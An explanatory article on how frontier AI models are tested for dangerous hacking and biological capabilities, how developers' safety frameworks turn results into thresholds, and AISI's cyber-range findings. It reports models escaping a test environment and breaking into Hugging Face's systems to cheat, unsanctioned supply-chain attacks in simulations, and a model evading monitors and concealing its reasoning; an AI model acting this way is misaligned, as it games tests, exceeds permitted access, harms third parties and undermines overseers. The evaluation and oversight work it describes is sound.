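# Measuring dangerous capabilities across frontier AI models and using the results to justify regulation

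## What dangerous capability evaluations are

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone build a biological weapon. Companies and government institutes run these tests mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable when released. Nearly all of them are large language models, which produce text and can also run programs and browse the web when other software connects them to tools. Leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their new models before release and publish many of the results. Lawmakers, officials and companies cite the results as reasons to restrict, delay or regulate models, or to leave them alone.

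### Origins

Dangerous capability evaluations took their present form in May 2023 with *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), a paper by 21 authors from AI companies, universities and non-profits. Developers already tested their models for bias and truthfulness. The paper proposed adding tests for much larger harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Dangerous capability evaluations would establish whether a model has any of nine listed abilities, including hacking, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", meaning that a model copies itself and pays for its own computing. Alignment evaluations would establish whether a model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully.

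Shevlane and colleagues also suggested, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. This rule is attractive because nobody has to predict who will use the model or how it will behave. They expected alignment tests to be harder to build than capability tests, because good behaviour in a narrow test is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it has a real opportunity to do harm.

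ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organisation METR, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. In March 2024 Google DeepMind published a fuller set of tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Mary Phuong and colleagues tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and the ability to reason about themselves. They found some early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

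### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

People arguing about test results often conflate what a model can do, what it tends to do, what its users can get from it, and the harm that follows. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is useful for illustrating the differences because testers examined its hacking from several of these angles.

Capability is what a model can do when someone gives it a goal and nothing holds it back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which company experts gave the model the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to find unknown vulnerabilities (software flaws) and write exploits (code that uses those flaws). The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer.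 That copy of the browser turned out to lack some of the protections in the official release, but Astra adapted the attack to the release in another 12 hours.

Propensity is what a model tends to do unasked, and a propensity measured in one type of situation may not carry over to another. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the episode. OpenAI then built "honeypot" tests, which pair a very hard hacking task with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the older model GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56% of these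 tests and Astra in none. But on September 28 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Safeguards limit users' access to a model's capabilities. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and reserve some functions for approved customers. Testers probe these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques meant to get past them. On OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

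A model that refuses harmful requests may still have the ability to fulfil them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that the institute had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. The effort required had changed, however. For biological requests, an expert took about 10 minutes to break one model and more than 7 hours to break another, with the two released six months apart. So it seems best to read a safeguard result as a measure of the effort an attacker needs. That effort can fall sharply in a day if someone publishes a new jailbreak, even though the model's capability stays the same.

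Risk is the likelihood and size of actual harm, and it depends on more than the model. CSIS pictures an actor climbing a ladder towards a gate, where the harmful outcome becomes feasible. The actor already has some of the rungs, such as money, staff, access and expertise, and a model can supply some of the missing ones. In the browser attack, an intelligence agency that employs people to write such exploits would gain mostly speed from Astra, whereas a small criminal gang might gain an ability it never had. Both would still need victims and have to get past their defences. Researchers use "uplift" for how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it, and "marginal risk" for the risk a model adds beyond existing tools.

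OpenAI describes two ways Astra's abilities could lead to serious harm. A malicious user could get past the safeguards, or the model itself could take unauthorised action with no malicious user involved. The model's own inclinations matter a great deal in the second case but hardly at all in the first.

So no single measure can represent risk. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for scoring how vulnerable models are to misuse, explains why. A test of hazardous knowledge overstates the danger because a model may refuse to provide that knowledge. A refusal rate understates it because the few answers the model does give may be the usable ones. A harmfulness rating covers only the answers the model gave. The three scores also use different units, so their sum would be meaningless.

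Most results that reach the news are about capability. AISI runs its hacking tests under what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters off and, in the tests the report describes, access to the open internet. AISI does this to learn what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards. A high score under those conditions does not show what the public product will do on request.

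### One test from start to finish

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows the usual steps.

Testers begin with a task, which at its simplest is a set of questions with known answers. For hacking, the standard format is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained puzzle in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". AISI has a suite of 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each tests a skill in isolation, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

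A real attack combines many skills, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes a long sequence of linked steps. It tested Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the range has no active defenders and that the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Design choices like these limit what the result can show.

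The model then needs a scaffold, the software that lets it act. In a basic scaffold, the model reads the task and writes a command, the software runs the command and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command, repeatedly. The quality of the scaffold can affect how well the model performs. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a single model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. This kind of work, which aims to bring out the most a model can do, is called elicitation.

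Testers must also decide when to stop an attempt, so they set a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write. (A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word.) AISI has used 2.5 million tokens for its ordinary CTFs, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the 100 million limit, so its score on the range partly reflects the budget AISI chose.

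Because a model's output varies from run to run, one attempt proves little, so AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at the attack. The model completed all 32 steps in three attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The number of full completions shows whether a model can carry out the whole attack, and the average step count separates models that fail early from models that nearly finish.

Two standard measures deal with repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the probability that a model succeeds on a single attempt, which testers estimate by the share of runs that succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

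pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its pass@1 is 30%, its pass@4 about 76% and its pass@10 about 97%. Pass@k is the relevant figure when an attacker can retry cheaply and unnoticed, but pass@1 is more relevant when the first failure would alert the target. Extra attempts also cost money, so OpenAI adds up the tokens from all four trials when it reports a pass@4 result.

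The formula applies to one task at a time, so using an average over many tasks can be misleading. On a set of ten long hacking scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Putting 59% into the formula would suggest that a few retries would solve every scenario, but Astra failed one of them on every attempt. Success rates from small samples are also imprecise. For example, three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

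Evaluators must also decide how to score refusals, because a model that declines to answer may still have the ability being tested. OpenAI reports two figures for this reason. On 60 questions about hands-on biological know-how, Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as failures and 90% with refusals counted as successes. The expert baseline was 80%, so the model scored below the experts by the first method and above them by the second.

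The last component is a human baseline, which gives the score a meaning outside the test. For question sets, testers have specialists answer the same questions. On one laboratory troubleshooting test, 36 virologists averaged 22% and Astra scored 56%. For hacking tasks, the baseline is usually the time a human expert would need. AISI estimates 20 hours for The Last Ones, but this is a judgement, since nobody timed a person doing it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on just over a third of its shorter tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

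### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing. Shevlane and colleagues saw no substitute for this, because a company's own staff know how the model works and have deeper access to it than outsiders. Government institutes also test models. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025, and sometimes works with its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Among non-profits, METR measures how long a software task a model can complete by itself, and SecureBio focuses on biology. Developers also bring in private firms, such as the security company Irregular, which ran the ten hacking scenarios above.

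Much of this work reaches the public through system cards, in which developers report their tests of a model at release. The card for GPT-6 Astra covers refusals, jailbreaks and alignment before dangerous capabilities, and it includes summaries of findings by Irregular and SecureBio. OpenAI cautions in the card that the capability scores are a lower bound, since better prompting or longer runs might reveal greater capability. The company revised the card several times in the month after publication, once to correct figures from a faulty test set-up.

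### Why testers compare generations

A score of 50% on a set of hacking tasks depends as much on the difficulty of the tasks as on the ability of the model. When testers give the same tasks to successive models, the choice of tasks affects every score in roughly the same way, so a change in the score is better evidence of a change in ability. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, which suit a person with under a year of experience. Two years later, the figure was 50%. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests to span a wide range of difficulty so that researchers could track an ability as it approached a capability threshold, a level set in advance at which stronger protections apply, before any model reached it.

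To keep results comparable over time, AISI limits every model in its long-run series to a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledges that this understates what recent models can do. Without the token cap, though, recent models succeed so often that the tasks no longer measure anything.

Once models score near the top of a test, which is known as saturation, testers can no longer use it to tell the models apart and have to replace it. Any record that covers several years, however careful, therefore combines results from different tests. OpenAI retired two of its hacking tests because of saturation before it assessed Astra, and it warns readers against comparing scores across old and new system cards.

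AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, reached this point almost at once. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed, all with their hacking safeguards disabled. The newer models still differ in time and cost. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which may explain some of the gap.

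## How developers turn test results into risk thresholds

Developers use safety frameworks to decide what follows from a test score. These company policies set capability thresholds and list the protections a model needs once it crosses one. METR counted twelve developers with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first frameworks were voluntary, but California and the European Union now require large developers to publish similar documents.

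OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two risk thresholds. A model is "High" if it makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of way to cause such harm. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both thresholds require safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

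OpenAI begins with automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached one of these levels. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. It also judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendation, so no test score triggers the safeguards automatically.

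Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, pairs each threshold with a list of what Anthropic plans to do and a list of what it thinks every developer should do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in version 3.1, uses "Critical Capability Levels" as its thresholds. When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind (2025) reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model.

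### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use such a weapon. Anthropic responds with a package of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). It includes classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

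Anthropic's higher threshold concerns novel weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be a few hundred. If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic has committed to extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to sharing with policymakers the most worrying routes to a weapon. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further and include security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, which Anthropic doesn't promise to achieve alone.

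OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. It rates a model Critical if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human help when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must then stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

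Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, set its threshold at the point where a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

OpenAI's definition compares models with a fixed 2021 baseline, so a model's rating stays the same when a competitor releases a similar one. If the comparison were with whatever is available today, the model would look less dangerous as soon as that happened. However, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, remains more protective than that developer, and judges that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise.

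### Hacking

OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model can reach this level by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI requires security and protection against misuse for these models, and it also requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before using it at large scale inside the company.

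As with biology, a model can reach Critical in two ways. One is to find and write working zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's makers, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The specified response is again to halt development until the developer has described adequate safeguards in writing.

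Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for hacking, so the company used its own discretion when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Google DeepMind does have a cyber level. In version 3.0, it was defined much like the biological one, as enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale.

### AI research

Companies set thresholds for AI research because a model that speeds up AI development could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress accelerated to twice its previous rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

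Anthropic defines doubling as two years of progress in one, compared with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. If developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double that rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

This definition has been hard to settle. In July 2026 Anthropic considered a case in which AI contributed a great deal to progress but other sources of progress slowed, so the overall pace stayed the same. It decided that this would not meet the definition, since the trend might continue. That makes sense if the aim is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also means a company could come to rely on AI for much of its research without crossing the threshold.

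A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The only specific requirement at that level is stronger security. A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months running, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework split the same two ideas into separate levels, one for AI progress well above historical rates and another for a model that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost.

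The consequences at Anthropic are much more extensive. The company plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of sabotage or theft, fund ambitious security research, and get at least one outside expert to review its risk assessment.

### What the revisions changed

Under the 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. In the most important recent change, Anthropic replaced this rule in February 2026 with plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, but acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

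The remaining firm commitments to delay apply only to models past the AI research threshold. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. The policy contains no firm commitment for what looks like the most likely case, where several companies are close together and some of them are careless.

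In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, and acknowledge when that risk is high even if its own models add little to it. Outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers a model past the AI research threshold and redactions prevent the public from judging the conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests a review.

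In its 2025 revision of the framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It made AI self-improvement a separate category and began studying whether models can deliberately underperform in tests or undermine their safeguards.

### Failing to rule a capability out

If a model fails at steps that a weapon-maker would have to complete, even when testers give it every reasonable advantage, that is good evidence that it is below the threshold. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is above the threshold, because answering questions about laboratory work is far easier than producing a weapon. So as models improve, there is a period when tests can no longer show that a model is below the threshold but can't show that it is above it either. Developers then say they "cannot rule out"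 the capability.

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold. It had not established that the model crossed it, but activated the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to that danger. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a requirement just before it applies.

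OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High for biology. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) later reported that the model "did indeed rate 'high'", which doesn't distinguish between treating a model as High and finding that it is. By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though every new model might reach High for hacking too, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for hacking.

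The precautionary approach is appealing because waiting for proof that a model can help to kill thousands of people would be reckless. But a developer that applies safeguards whenever the evidence is unclear will sometimes apply them to a model that doesn't need them, and safeguards block some legitimate research. People who cite the activation of safeguards as evidence that a model is dangerous are claiming more than the developer found.

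On August 7, 2026, after a few days of tests on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. By then, OpenAI had evidence from the browser attack described earlier, and Astra had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

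Testers can confirm that a model is capable of hacking by letting it attack real software in isolation and seeing whether it succeeds. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so the finding in biological evaluations is likely to remain "cannot rule out" for much longer.

### What OpenAI did at the Critical level

When OpenAI wrote the instruction to halt development, in April 2025, it did not specify what safeguards would allow development to resume. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of that version of the framework, pointed out the gap at the time. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on August 18, 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the update as future work.

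OpenAI then stopped the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it held back its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) until August 28. It required automated monitoring wherever Astra used tools, which took roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. OpenAI expected staff to stop an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

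OpenAI declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, and released the model two days later. During the weeks when the company could say only that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, the instruction to halt did not clearly apply. Once it did apply, OpenAI considered the condition for continuing already met. The threshold did lead OpenAI to delay a major product and pay for extensive extra monitoring, but the company decided for itself when the rule applied and what would satisfy it.

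Some evidence counted against the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because it found the model less likely to break rules in the first place.

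### The biology decisions of 2026

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower chemical and biological threshold. This mattered little in practice, because the ASL-3 protections had been standard on its strongest models since 2025. In November, Anthropic judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

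The second decision matters more because it is a claim that the model lacks an ability. That claim is also hard to test. Testers can check a model's answers about a known pathogen, but they have no correct answers to compare against for a weapon nobody has made. They have to ask specialists whether the model's work is as good as that of the few hundred people it would need to replace.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major model release in detail, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. When ability rises gradually, a developer will see one model come close to a threshold before another crosses it. The earlier model's results give no such warning of a sudden jump, so the developer has to rely on testing the new model properly before anyone uses it.

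Anthropic once set a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the danger level. It dropped the fixed figure in October 2024, arguing that the science of evaluation was too immature to say how large the buffer should be. That is probably true, but this uncertainty is also a reason to have a buffer.

### Expert judgement after saturation

Fixed tests constrain a developer most when models fail them. Once a model scores near the top, the developer must decide what the score means, usually without an agreed method. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. It also relied on experts who watched Astra attack hardened software.

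Those experts produced much better evidence than the saturated test did. But someone still had to decide whether successes against a browser and an operating system, together with the test results, amounted to the "many hardened real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's definition, which doesn't quantify any of those terms.

Anthropic has moved further away from fixed tests. In 2024 it stopped specifying evaluations in advance, because they could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. It now asks for a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, and concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation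 before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper treats the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power as a distant ideal.

Developers probably cannot avoid judgement altogether, because a rigid test soon goes out of date, but the people judging mostly work for the company that wants to release the model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, raises this objection. It welcomes two additions from April 2026, a stricter security level and a new set of "Tracked Capability Levels" that supplement the critical ones. But it finds the new governance section thin, and criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. The same criticism largely applies to OpenAI, which may seek outside opinions but leaves the decision to its own leadership. Anthropic has gone somewhat further by giving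 the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review.

### Anthropic's release pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He wrote that it had separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. Press reports tended to conflate the two measures.

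Neither the training delay nor the release pause followed from crossing a threshold. Anthropic had just judged Mythos 5.2 to be below the higher biological threshold, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. The release pause depends on the quality of the safeguards, whereas a capability threshold depends on what the model can do. In April 2026, Anthropic had added a statement that it might pause development or release in cases its formal commitments didn't cover.

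When it made the announcement, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic also decides whether to extend the training delay, and according to Nolan, Amodei was prepared to do so if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

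## Measuring cyber-offence across model generations

AISI has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, and its results are the longest public series of their kind. The institute started with questions in a chat window, moved on to capture-the-flag tasks, and added cyber ranges as the best models began to solve the hardest of those tasks. Both the scores and how soon AISI has needed harder tests show the models' progress.

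### From chat questions to capture-the-flag tasks

A chat test can show what a model knows about hacking, but it doesn't give the model a system to attack. A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge provides a target and tools, and retrieving the flag proves success without anyone having to interpret the result. AISI sorts its CTFs into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

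The best models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% to 50% in the two years to late 2025. Progress on expert tasks started later but was faster. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI states that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The apprentice and expert figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier tiers and 50 million on the two harder ones.

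The private security firm Irregular saw the change at about the same time in its own tests. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* covers a set of private puzzles called Atomic Tasks, each testing one skill, such as analysing an unfamiliar network protocol. On the hard tier, the leading models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn.

Irregular keeps these tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training, as they can with public tests. On Cybench, a widely used public benchmark, scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, but some of the older scores include a downward correction because the models had probably seen the tasks before. Irregular's scaffolds changed along with the models, so its trend combines better models with better software around them, whereas AISI uses the same simple scaffold throughout its long-run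 series. Cybench and Irregular's series both show hard tasks becoming solvable during 2025, and because their flaws are so different, the finding is fairly secure.

AISI's short tasks soon became too easy for the best models. The suite included six tasks that AISI expected to take an expert at least eight hours. AISI reports that even with the small token budget, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI also uses this suite to estimate time horizons, the length of task a model can complete. Those estimates became very uncertain for the newest models because the suite had no harder tasks to test them on.

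Short tasks also leave out much of what makes a real intrusion difficult. In late 2025 Irregular described models that usually wrote correct commands and read system logs well, but had trouble sticking to a plan over thousands of actions, remembering what they had learned about a network, and abandoning an approach that wasn't working. A model can do well on CTFs despite these problems.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

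AISI built its first two cyber ranges to test longer attacks. The Last Ones is the 32-step company network described earlier. Cooling Tower has only 7 steps, but its target is an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network, and AISI has planted weaknesses that lead from one step to the next.

AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. At 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for the oldest model, GPT-4o, to 9.8 for the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, and each generation did better than the one before. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, so scores are comparable only at the same token budget.

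Step counts also make a model look closer to finishing than it is. The best single run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or more than two-thirds. But AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, so the slowest work comes late. AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours, which indicates how rough these human baselines are.

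Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI tested two checkpoints of it, which are versions Anthropic saved at different points in the model's development. The earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and its average of 22 steps matched the best single run by any model in the paper. It never completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range. The later checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

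With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. But the later checkpoint also did something on Cooling Tower that no model had done before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

The research group Epoch AI notes that Anthropic gave the later checkpoint to the organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Some early comparisons used the weaker checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. This partly explains the dispute over how large a jump Mythos Preview was. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what frontier models can do, so a test result applies to a particular checkpoint and may not hold for others released under the same name.

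The earlier checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network it had to cross, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Older models had done much worse on this range. The most recent ones in AISI's paper averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the 7 steps, and no run got past 3.

AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview results that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

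Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, have lagged behind the frontier by 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests and by less in a later AISI comparison. But that comparison covers frontier progress only up to February 2026, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Zero Energy

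After testing Mythos Preview, AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. It built a series of harder ranges, and on December 1, 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. The range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, helped review the security design.

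Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest description. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity on individual machines. The model starts on an attacking machine without a login for the company's systems. AISI tells it to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and gives it no further guidance.

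AISI planted no route to that goal on Zero Energy, and the designers tried to build a network that had none. If every model had failed, nobody could have known whether the models were too weak or the network was secure. The designers of The Last Ones know that the attack is possible there because they built the path themselves. A success on Zero Energy is stronger evidence than one on the older ranges, because the model must have found something that the designers and reviewers missed.

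GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 74% (at 95% confidence), but luck could not plausibly explain the difference between Sol and the two Astra models.

GPT-6.2 Astra was the faster and cheaper of the two. Constantin reports that its best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, about a third of its median of 15.4 hours and $168. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million AISI had allowed Mythos Preview on a much easier network. The growth in AISI's budgets over the years therefore can't explain this result.

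AISI also saw behaviour that it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about how the network's defences worked, and they built or repaired their own tools. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company with the same network:

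- AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards.
- The endpoint protection was automatic, and no security team or AI system responded to its alerts.
- AISI turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that isolates login secrets, because they did not work well on simulated machines.
- The systems had only the security updates available before September 2026.

The range also had a misconfigured router, which let the attacking machine reach protected internal services directly. AISI had intended the model to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. The model effectively started with a foothold inside the network, as on the earlier ranges. Zero Energy therefore provides good evidence that these models can take over a well-configured network from within, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside.

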